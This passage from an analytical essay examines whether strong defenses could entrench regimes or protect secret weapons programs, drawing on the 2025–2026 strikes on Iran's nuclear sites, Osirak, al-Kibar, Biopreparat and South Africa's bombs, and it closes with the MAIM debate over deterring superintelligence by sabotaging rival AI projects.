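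Even an attacker with the advantage might hold back for fear of retaliation. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) points out that no attacker could be sure of killing everyone, because some people might survive in distant habitats or on colony ships and strike back. The same threat would protect a tyranny with a few hidden survivors as well as it would protect any other society.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that space settlers could redirect asteroids as "planetoid bombs", according to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of his book *Dark Skies*. A critic in The Space Review replies that asteroids are much worse weapons than nuclear bombs. The asteroid threat is probably a poor reason to expect space to favor attackers, since anyone able to redirect an asteroid could presumably build a nuclear bomb.

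### How temporary power could become permanent

A regime could last indefinitely without having permanent defenses at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" because the regime improves its defenses faster than new dangers can bring it down.

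Suppose a regime has a constant 3 percent chance of collapsing each year. It has an even chance of lasting about 23 years, a 5 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. So a low yearly risk of collapse does not make a regime permanent if that risk stays constant.

Now suppose the regime's risk of falling is 10 percent in the first period and halves each period after that. Its chance of never falling is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 percent. The result depends on how fast the risk shrinks.

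| Risk of falling in successive periods | Chance of surviving 10 periods | Chance of surviving 1,000 periods | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 35% | almost zero | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the period) | 74% | 47% | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime can last forever only if all its future risks add up to a finite total. In the last row they add up to 20 percent. In the middle row the risk keeps shrinking, but the total grows without limit, so the regime eventually falls.

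Even a tyranny that eventually falls could last so long that, for its subjects, it would hardly differ from a permanent one. If the risk of collapse stays at 10 percent per period but each period is twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, ten periods last more than 10,000 years. The regime would have a 35 percent chance of surviving all of them.

More than half of the total risk in the halving case comes in the first period. Outsiders who wanted to stop such a regime would therefore have their best chance early, perhaps before it looked permanent. Finnveden and colleagues add that leaders might not start out intending to rule forever. AGI might speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need very stable institutions just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Making those institutions last much longer might take little extra effort.

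The calculation doesn't show that any regime could keep halving its risk. A single danger it couldn't reduce, such as a tiny yearly chance of a catastrophic software flaw, would bring the survival odds back toward zero. History also gives little reason to expect a defensive advantage to last. Cannon ended the castle's long advantage, though NDU Press (2021) notes that societies first had to develop the political and economic systems to produce and sustain these weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a case where the advantage never arrived. The United States invested heavily in its Strategic Defense Initiative to stop incoming nuclear missiles, but could not build an impermeable shield.

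MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches gave only temporary protection. He thinks protection could last in the future because of technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technologies are left to invent. If defenders had the advantage then, no new weapon could take it away. But nobody knows whether they would have it, and a regime would have to survive every invention made before that point. It could ban dangerous research at home, but it couldn't stop research abroad unless it controlled the other countries too.

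If defenses did become unbeatable while many countries were still independent, they would protect the tyrant's neighbors too. One or more tyrannies would then last alongside other states, but none would rule everyone. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, doubted that even this would be stable. Undying institutions with conflicting values might keep competing, and natural selection would then determine which survived. Unbeatable defenses would stop them from conquering one another, but they could still race for unclaimed territory, so a tyranny might keep everything it had yet end up with a tiny share of the world.

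## Can preventive strikes stop a weapons program that is buried in rock?

Bombs can shut down a buried factory, but they are much worse at destroying material stored in a tunnel or the knowledge of the factory's staff. This weakens the objection that strong defenses would protect secret weapons programs from attack, since rock already shields part of what outsiders would want to destroy.

Iran is the best test because American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in 2026. Israel's earlier raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria show the possible longer-term effects.

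### How a mountain defeats a bomb

A bunker-busting bomb has a heavy steel case that keeps it intact as it enters the ground. A delayed fuse then sets off the explosive below the surface, where more of its energy goes into the ground as a shock wave than in a surface blast.

The largest bunker-busting bomb in the American arsenal is the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs 30,000 pounds, including a 5,000-pound warhead. Only the B-2 stealth bomber can deliver it in combat. It can reportedly penetrate 60 meters into the ground before exploding, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). Fordow, Iran's best-protected uranium enrichment plant, is reportedly at least 80 meters down. Estimates for Pickaxe Mountain, a newer tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment plant,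 range from 80 to 100 meters.

The 60-meter figure is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of ground it refers to. *Penetration Equations* (C. W. Young, Sandia National Laboratories, 1997) gives a formula in which a bomb's depth is proportional to an index of how easily the ground gives way. The index is around 5 for sand and below 1 for strong, unbroken rock. If the GBU-57 reaches 60 meters in sand, it would reach only about 10 meters in rock with an index of 0.8. Eight bombs would then have to go down exactly the same hole to reach a hall 80 meters below. This is a rough guide, because the shock wave does damage beyond the point where the bomb stops. But it suggests that granite, like that at Pickaxe Mountain, is a much better shield than simply comparing 60 meters with 80 implies.

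The depths are uncertain too. Some analysts estimate the depth of the complex at Pickaxe Mountain from the heaps of excavated rock visible in satellite images. But a tunnel of a given length and width produces the same heap whether it runs level or slopes downward, so the heaps are better evidence of the complex's size than of its depth. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Financial Times in 2025 that the most sensitive parts of Fordow were half a mile underground. That is about ten times the usual estimate, though he may have meant the distance along the tunnel.

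The design of the entrances adds to the protection that depth provides. The entrances at Pickaxe Mountain curve in a U shape, which could keep a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and would weaken a shock wave from outside. Builders can put heavy blast doors behind the bend to hold back more of the pressure. At Isfahan, where Iran has another tunnel complex, satellite images from late 2025 show two staggered barriers outside one entrance, each up to about 4 meters thick. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso call them chicane barriers in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Trucks can drive around the barriers, which would probably still block a cruise missile.

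Iran also spreads out its facilities and equipment. It has many other underground sites around the country. At Natanz, workers scattered at least 19 cooling units around the grounds after the 2025 bombing, presumably so that one more attack couldn't destroy them all.

### Why a factory is easier to stop than a store

A buried factory still needs air, electricity, workers and supplies from the surface. In April 2021, saboteurs widely believed to be Israeli blew up the power supply at Iran's Natanz plant. The blackout damaged thousands of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, though no bomb had reached them. Israel attacked the plant's electricity again in June 2025, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the sudden loss of power had very probably wrecked most of the machines underground.

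The United States bombed Fordow through its ventilation shafts to get past the rock. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that crews aimed six bombs at each of two shafts. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to knock off a concrete cap, and the next four were meant to fly down the shaft and explode inside the complex, with the sixth as a spare.

A plan like this depends on knowing where the shafts are and where they lead. CSIS infers from the precision of the Fordow attack that the planners knew the layout well and possibly had blueprints. They may know less about Pickaxe Mountain. Any underground plant needs ventilation, but outsiders don't know whether the shafts there are a similar weak point, and Iran has had time to learn from Fordow.

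An attacker who can't reach the halls can collapse the entrances instead. The United States did this at Isfahan with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and CSIS thinks Washington may prefer the same method for Pickaxe Mountain. Everything inside may survive, but the owner can't use it until somebody digs it out, which can happen quickly. Albright and colleagues think Iran probably got into Isfahan's northern tunnel within days of the strike, before closing it for several weeks to build a stronger entrance.

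These weak points matter much less if the tunnel is only used for storage. Enriched uranium in sealed containers doesn't need fresh air, electricity or a daily shift of workers. An attack on the shafts and generators can therefore stop a country from enriching more uranium while leaving its existing stockpile in place.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The attacks hit Iran's three main nuclear sites in different ways.

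| Site | Main attack | Visible damage | What outsiders could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | 12 GBU-57s on the ventilation shafts | both shafts wrecked | condition of the centrifuge hall |
| Natanz | repeated Israeli strikes and 2 GBU-57s | a hole directly above the enrichment hall, main and backup power wrecked | how many centrifuges could still work |
| Isfahan | bombs on surface buildings, Tomahawks on the tunnel entrances | the uranium conversion plant in ruins | condition of the tunnels and what was in them |

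Officials immediately disagreed about what the strikes had achieved. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of only a few months in a preliminary assessment that was leaked. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild, and a Pentagon spokesman later put the setback at up to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

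Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. A country might get a few hundred centrifuges running in months and still need years to replace its whole industry. Iran had lost other facilities besides its enrichment halls, including the Isfahan conversion plant, without which it would struggle to make more uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges.

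Later evidence suggests a longer delay than the leaked assessment did, at least at the known plants. Five months after the war, Albright and colleagues found that Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium or build centrifuges in significant numbers. They saw almost no repair work at Fordow and Natanz. But the claim that the program had been "obliterated" was also wrong, because the strikes did not destroy all of it and nobody could show that they had destroyed its most valuable material.

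The attackers also targeted scientists. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, cites the Israeli ambassador to France, who said the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists. Such people have tacit knowledge, practical skill that can't be fully written down, and replacing it can take years of training. Israel's infiltration of the program also created distrust. Iran arrested more than 700 people on suspicion of spying, and some surviving scientists reportedly asked for new bodyguards because they didn't trust the ones they had. An organization with this much distrust probably works slowly, even if its buildings are intact. But Rodgers notes that Iran has rebuilt and recruited after earlier assassinations and sabotage.

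### What happened to the uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025. This means that 60 percent of the uranium was uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

The step from 60 to 90 percent enrichment is fairly small. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 988 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 60 percent, and then only 4 more to reach 90. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran's stock would therefore be enough for about ten bombs, and it is small enough to move in a few vehicles.

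The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms is a total for the country, and the agency hasn't said that all of it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, though news reports sometimes place it all there. Before the war, Iran also kept enriched uranium at Fordow and Natanz. In early 2026 the agency reported for the first time that some of the 60 percent material had been in the Isfahan tunnels, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). In March, Grossi said the agency believed that "a significant amount" was there.

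Neither statement gives a measured quantity, and nobody has checked since the bombing. The agency concluded in its September 2026 report that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Isfahan probably holds a large part of the stock, but how much is unknown.

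The condition of the tunnels is also in doubt. Albright and colleagues thought the damage inside could be severe, because the Tomahawks might have carried newer warheads that penetrate better. Diplomats later told Reuters that the complex seemed largely unharmed. The second view fits better with Iran's decision to build missile barriers outside, since Iran would have little reason to protect tunnels that were empty and ruined. But this is an inference from what is visible outside the tunnels.

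Outsiders have to rely on such inferences because inspectors no longer visit these sites. The IAEA had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Iran has not let inspectors return to any site bombed that month. In June 2026, the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In November, the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

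The bombing therefore reduced Iran's known working centrifuges from thousands to few or none, but it also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who had regularly checked its declared stock of uranium, leaving no one able to check it. The bombing didn't force Iran to do this, and Iran had already been restricting inspectors for years, but the response was predictable.

### The war of 2026 and Pickaxe Mountain

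The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that offered Iran temporary sanctions relief and required it, at minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran was to do this on site under IAEA supervision, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026).

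Dilution would have dealt with the enriched uranium that the bombs left behind. To bring 440.9 kilograms down from 60 percent enrichment to 5 percent, a common level for reactor fuel, Iran would have to mix in about five tonnes of depleted uranium. It would then need a large working centrifuge plant to enrich the uranium again, which bombing is fairly good at destroying.

But the war resumed on July 7, and at the start of December negotiators still had not revived the talks, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, Nakhoul and Irish (2026) cited officials and former negotiators who feared that fighting could resume before diplomats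 found a way to end the conflict. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief had repeated that the enriched uranium would stay in the country.

Iran kept building at Pickaxe Mountain throughout this period. The site was itself a response to a July 2020 fire, probably caused by sabotage, in a centrifuge assembly hall on the surface at Natanz. Iran's nuclear chief then announced that the country would build a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain".

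Satellite images show that Iran finished a security wall around the site and extended the tunnel entrances after the strikes of June 2025. In 2026, radar images showed more activity on the site's roads than in any earlier year, while the heaps of excavated rock shrank. CSIS infers that Iran had largely stopped digging and was fitting out the inside. The work continued at a high rate under the June memorandum, although Iran had promised to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program". Iran could argue that construction was consistent with this promise because it had been building there for six years.

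The IAEA has never inspected the mountain, and nobody outside Iran knows for certain what it is for. It could hold the assembly hall that Iran announced, an enrichment plant or workshops for turning uranium into metal. Israel believes Iran has moved centrifuges and part of its uranium there, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026). Satellite images don't show whether the centrifuges are there, but the continuing construction suggests that the site can't enrich uranium yet.

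Trump has threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain several times since July. When a reporter asked whether Iran had put centrifuges there, he replied that "we don't have it on record" and that what mattered was the uranium (Sutherland and Cleary, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*, 2026). In early November he again declined to rule out an attack (Sputnik, *Trump Again Does Not Rule Out US Strikes on Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). No strike on the tunnels had been publicly reported by the start of December. A satellite image from March shows a destroyed vehicle at the site, so something may have hit the surface.

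Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) claims that available weapons cannot reach the complex. Iranian state media would probably claim this whether or not it was true, but CSIS also doubts that GBU-57s would destroy the complex and notes that the United States has a limited supply of them.

In September 2025 the United States awarded a contract for a prototype of a bomb to succeed the GBU-57, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Grossi*. A year later, *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) linked activity at an underground test site in New Mexico to a possible attack on the mountain. A better bomb would help, but the attackers would still need to know where to aim it.

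### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The reactor was above ground, and the attack took only a couple of minutes. For years, many people cited the attack as proof that a single raid can end a nuclear program.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded nearly the opposite in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the raid, Iraq was exploring how it might one day build a bomb but had no organized program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have watched it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a secret weapons program and released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to help run it.

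The new program used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, so it didn't need a large reactor that foreigners would notice. It also grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to about 7,000, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter.

Iraq mostly hid its nuclear weapons work in ordinary-looking buildings rather than under mountains, and that protected it well. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Six weeks of heavy bombing left much of the program intact, and inspectors destroyed most of what remained.

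Defenders of the raid can fairly point out that enriching uranium was slower and harder than using a working reactor might have been, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli commander for making his job easier. Whether the raid did so depends on what Iraq would have done with Osirak. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about the supervision and the lack of a program, Saddam probably wouldn't have had a plutonium bomb by 1990. But he might have expelled the French and the inspectors once the reactor was running, so the raid may have removed a real danger while creating another.

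### Syria after al-Kibar

Syria is the better example of a successful strike. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Syria bulldozed the ruins and put up another building on top. American intelligence officials said the destroyed building was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor, which Syria denied. There is no good evidence that Syria ever tried to build another reactor.

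A few differences from Iraq probably explain why. Syria's known program depended on one large surface building that it couldn't have built without foreign help, and the raid exposed the supplier. Syria was also poorer than Iraq had been in 1981. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which spared President Bashar al-Assad a public humiliation and made it easier for him to do nothing.

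The later civil war makes the case for the raid much stronger. In 2014, the Islamic State captured much of the surrounding province. If the reactor had been running, the group might have gained control of it. The war also weakens the comparison with Iraq, because after 2011 Assad had little money or attention for a new reactor, even if he wanted one.

Iran's ability to rebuild is closer to Iraq's than to Syria's. It designs and makes its own centrifuges, has trained scientists for decades and has several underground sites. It also has a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, which neither Iraq nor Syria had when Israel attacked them.

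### How much time can a strike buy?

Three countries are too few to establish a general rule. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other state before, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

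*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) found that some of the attacks had delayed a program, but that the benefits were limited and depended heavily on the circumstances. The record is hard to interpret because most of the attacks came during wars already under way, so bombing was only one of the pressures on the target. Governments also tend to attack the programs that frighten them most. The leaders of those programs might be more determined than the leaders of programs that nobody bombs, which would make strikes look less useful than they are.

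The strikes on Iran, Iraq and Syria suggest that what an attack destroys is mostly replaceable, though sometimes at great cost.

| Part of a program | What a strike can do | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | wreck them, especially on the surface | other sites, and the ability to build deeper |
| Centrifuges and reactors | destroy them or make them unusable | designs, spare parts and sometimes suppliers |
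| People | kill leading scientists and frighten others | their colleagues, students and written records |
| Nuclear material | bury it or block access to it | most of the material, perhaps in an unknown place |
| Motive | show that the work is dangerous | the original reasons for wanting a bomb, and often a new one |

Strikes could either weaken or strengthen the motive of Iran's leaders to build a bomb. They might decide that a nuclear program only gets them attacked, or that nobody would have dared to attack a country that already had a nuclear weapon. The second lesson is tempting because North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006 and no one has invaded it.

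The best argument for striking is that a delay of two years may be enough for a ruler to die, a negotiation to succeed or an economy to run out of money. If the target starts again, the attacker can strike again. Iran's case partly supports this argument. More than a year after the first bombing, no one had publicly shown that Iran was enriching uranium again, though no inspector could check.

Repeated strikes become risky because the attacker has to succeed every time. Suppose a country needs two years to build each new plant, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and wrecking each one before it produces enough for a bomb. The attacker then has about a 59 percent chance of stopping five plants in a row, and so delaying the program for ten years. If the chance for each plant is only 70 percent, the chance of stopping all five falls to 17 percent. A strike could easily cause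 that drop from 90 to 70 percent if it drives out inspectors and leads the country to build its next plant deeper in a mountain.

Always responding with strikes also means fighting repeatedly. CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months "insufficient and unsustainable", and thinks only a deal that outsiders can verify is likely to last. Sometimes accepting the weapon is the better choice. American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war, although nobody could have been sure at the time that it wouldn't.

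Better air defenses would change this record more than deeper tunnels would. The B-2s reached Fordow after Israel had spent nine days destroying Iranian air defenses, and the aircraft that bombed Osirak and al-Kibar got past Iraqi and Syrian air defenses. If defenders could reliably shoot down bombers and missiles, Syria could have kept its reactor in the open desert, and Natanz would still have its electricity. Stronger air defenses would therefore take a real option away from outsiders, mainly against reactors, power supplies and large factories. They would make much less difference for uranium in a deep tunnel, which the United States has not shown it can destroy even when its bombers get through.

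## Would strong defenses lead to more secret weapons work or less?

If defenders could beat every weapon, other countries would have no reason to look for secret laboratories. The worry about hidden weapons therefore applies only if territory and buildings are easy to protect but at least one weapon still favors the attacker.

The usual example is an engineered pathogen. The Course Correct notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology. He thinks new technology could shift the balance toward defense. Secrecy makes defense harder, because a company can prepare a vaccine against a disease it knows about, but usually not against a strain that exists only in a foreign laboratory's freezer. Secrecy matters less for air filters, which catch new viruses about as well as old ones.

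In a mixed world, strong defenses would give some governments less reason to build secret weapons but make it safer for others to try.

### Fear and opportunity

The main reason to expect less secret work is that strong defenses can ease the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors become less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state can then make itself safer without alarming anyone, and it can tell from its neighbors' purchases whether they are planning an attack.

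The second condition is hard to meet in biology. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine does much of the same work as one that grows it for a weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits the vaccine work but forbids the weapons work. Stronger borders would make a government less afraid of invasion, but they wouldn't help it tell whether its neighbor's laboratory is working on vaccines or weapons.

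Defensive equipment can also frighten people. In The Course Correct's invented world, Nationplace might stockpile defenses against Countryland and panic Stateground, which is already exposed, into arming for attack. Real missile defenses can have the same effect. A shield that stops only 5 missiles is useless against 100, but it might be enough if a surprise attack has already destroyed the other 95. The shield's owner may want only protection, but a rival can reasonably see it as preparation for striking first. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defenses, though Russia might have wanted them anyway.

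Strong defenses also reduce what a government loses if it is caught, which could offset the security dilemma. Suppose a government builds a secret weapon only if the weapon is worth more to it than the cost of the work plus the expected loss from exposure. The work costs 4, and outsiders have an even chance of discovering it. If they can bomb the site, the government loses 14 when discovered, for an expected loss of 7, so it builds the weapon only if it is worth more than 11. If strong defenses rule out bombing, the government loses only 8 when discovered, mostly from sanctions. The expected loss falls to 4, and the government builds any weapon worth more than 8.

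| Government's motive | Value of the weapon without strong defenses | Decision | Value with strong defenses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of invasion | 12 | builds (12 − 4 − 7 = 1) | 6 | stops (6 − 4 − 4 = −2) |
| Ambition | 10 | holds back (10 − 4 − 7 = −1) | 10 | builds (10 − 4 − 4 = 2) |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A frightened government has less use for the weapon once it is safe from invasion, while an ambitious one wants it as much as before and has less to lose by pursuing it. Van Evera's claim that states hide more when conquest is easy therefore fits frightened governments much better than ambitious ones.

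### When an attacker no longer fears its own weapon

A defense can also make a weapon more attractive to use. In The Course Correct's story, for example, Countryland's walls freed Stateground to release its stockpiled pathogens.

Suppose Stateground would gain 20 from the attack and lose 100 if the epidemic came back across the border. With open borders, the chance of that is 40 percent, so the expected loss is 40 and attacking makes no sense. If the walls cut the chance to 5 percent, the expected loss from the same pathogen falls to 5 and the attack looks worthwhile.

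The story depends on very tight borders. Travelers could still carry the disease to Stateground through a third country, and Covid-19 reached almost every country, including many that closed their borders early. Stateground would also have to get the pathogen past the walls, and it might face retaliation. But even without a wall, a government could remove the fear of its own weapon by secretly vaccinating its population, though the weapon would be nearly useless if everybody had the vaccine.

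### Surviving a strike and escaping notice

A weapons site can survive an attack without being secret. Iran's Fordow plant is deep inside a mountain, but its location has been public since 2009. A laboratory in a rented office could escape notice for years, though a single bomb would destroy it.

Burying a site to protect it may make it easier to find, because digging leaves traces. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other structures. Outsiders might therefore find a tunnel without knowing what it is for.

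Better walls, deeper tunnels and stronger air defenses mainly help a site survive. Concealment depends more on a good cover story, equipment with innocent uses and employees who keep quiet, all of which the Soviet biological weapons program had.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries. About a year later, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that made vaccines and other medicines while secretly developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its scientists also bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, so that an enemy's existing medicines would fail.

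Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the agency employed about 30,000 people at its peak and the whole Soviet program about 60,000. By his account, one factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

Most of this work took place in ordinary laboratories and factories, which bombs could easily have destroyed. American satellites photographed some of the sites, but a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes medicine or pesticide, and the treaty didn't provide for inspectors.

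In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1994, fifteen years after the leak, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

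Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the program when he defected to Britain in October 1989, about sixteen years after it was founded. He described a program roughly ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the next year that the program had existed.

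The Soviet Union had little reason to fear conquest in those years, since it had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Biopreparat is therefore strong evidence that a government may build catastrophic weapons in secret even if it is well defended. The arsenal also reduced the consequences of exposure. After Pasechnik revealed the program, Britain and the United States could not consider bombing it, and they protested in private, though partly because they didn't want to weaken the Soviet reformer Mikhail Gorbachev.

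Fear was still part of the motive. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek says that he and his colleagues assumed it was cheating. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, the FBI had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false hints of a hidden American program. Alibek changed his mind after he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons work. An earlier tour might have reassured him in a way that stronger borders could not.

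Scientists' ambitions mattered too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, helped persuade the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that genetics could produce new weapons, which brought money to a field that Stalin's government had crippled. A safer border would not have weakened those ambitions.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa fits the security dilemma better. In 1977, a Soviet satellite found the country's nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and foreign pressure stopped the planned test. But from the late 1970s, the white-minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs in an unremarkable building near Pretoria and started on a seventh. The public learned of them only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled them.

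De Klerk said his predecessors had feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola. After the Cubans agreed in 1988 to leave, and as the Cold War was ending, he ordered the bombs dismantled. This fits the idea that a frightened state gives up a weapon when it feels safer. But his government was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and it may not have wanted its successors to inherit nuclear weapons.

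South Africa's program also shows that outsiders can discover one part of a project and still miss the most important part, because a test shaft in the desert is much easier to recognize from space than a bomb workshop.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A recent proposal would keep AI projects easy to attack so that no state gains sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with such control might be able to dominate every other state. They expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds, starting with spying and cyberattacks and possibly going as far as missile strikes on data centers and power plants. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

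Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on prevention instead of revenge. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, says that MAIM's supporters might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. A rival that can see inside a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack is less likely to bomb it.

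On this view, strong defenses around data centers would be dangerous. If no one could sabotage attempts to build superintelligence, the first state to succeed might use it to break through everyone else's defenses.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat would be reliable even today. A state could put data centers underground or spread the work over many sites, and it could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. They also point out that a trained AI model is a file, so an attack on the data center that produced it may come too late if the owner has already copied the file elsewhere. Running many copies would still take a lot of computing power.

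Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced data centers are too big and produce too much heat to hide underground easily. Hardening them would also be expensive and slow the project down. If a state hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, they say, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its hostile intent.

The last part of this reply is weak, for the reason Jervis gave. A hardened data center looks much the same whether its owner wants to dominate the world or only fears sabotage, and MAIM itself gives states reason to fear sabotage. Rivals would learn more about the owner's intentions from a refusal to negotiate than from the hardening.

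Sabotage also has to happen at the right time. The key assumption, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that there is a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it leads to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and call for an attack, or they might watch the chips carefully and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less equipment than competing American models.

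Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond once AI fully automates AI research. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will happen at about 25 percent, by which he means that threats or attacks will delay the leading country by at least six months. Assuming that the United States leads, he multiplies the chances that China will expect to lose its power (70 percent), that China will then attack American AI projects (60 percent) and that the United States will back down (60 percent). But the steps aren't fully independent, as he acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

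### Can a country hide or harden a large data center?

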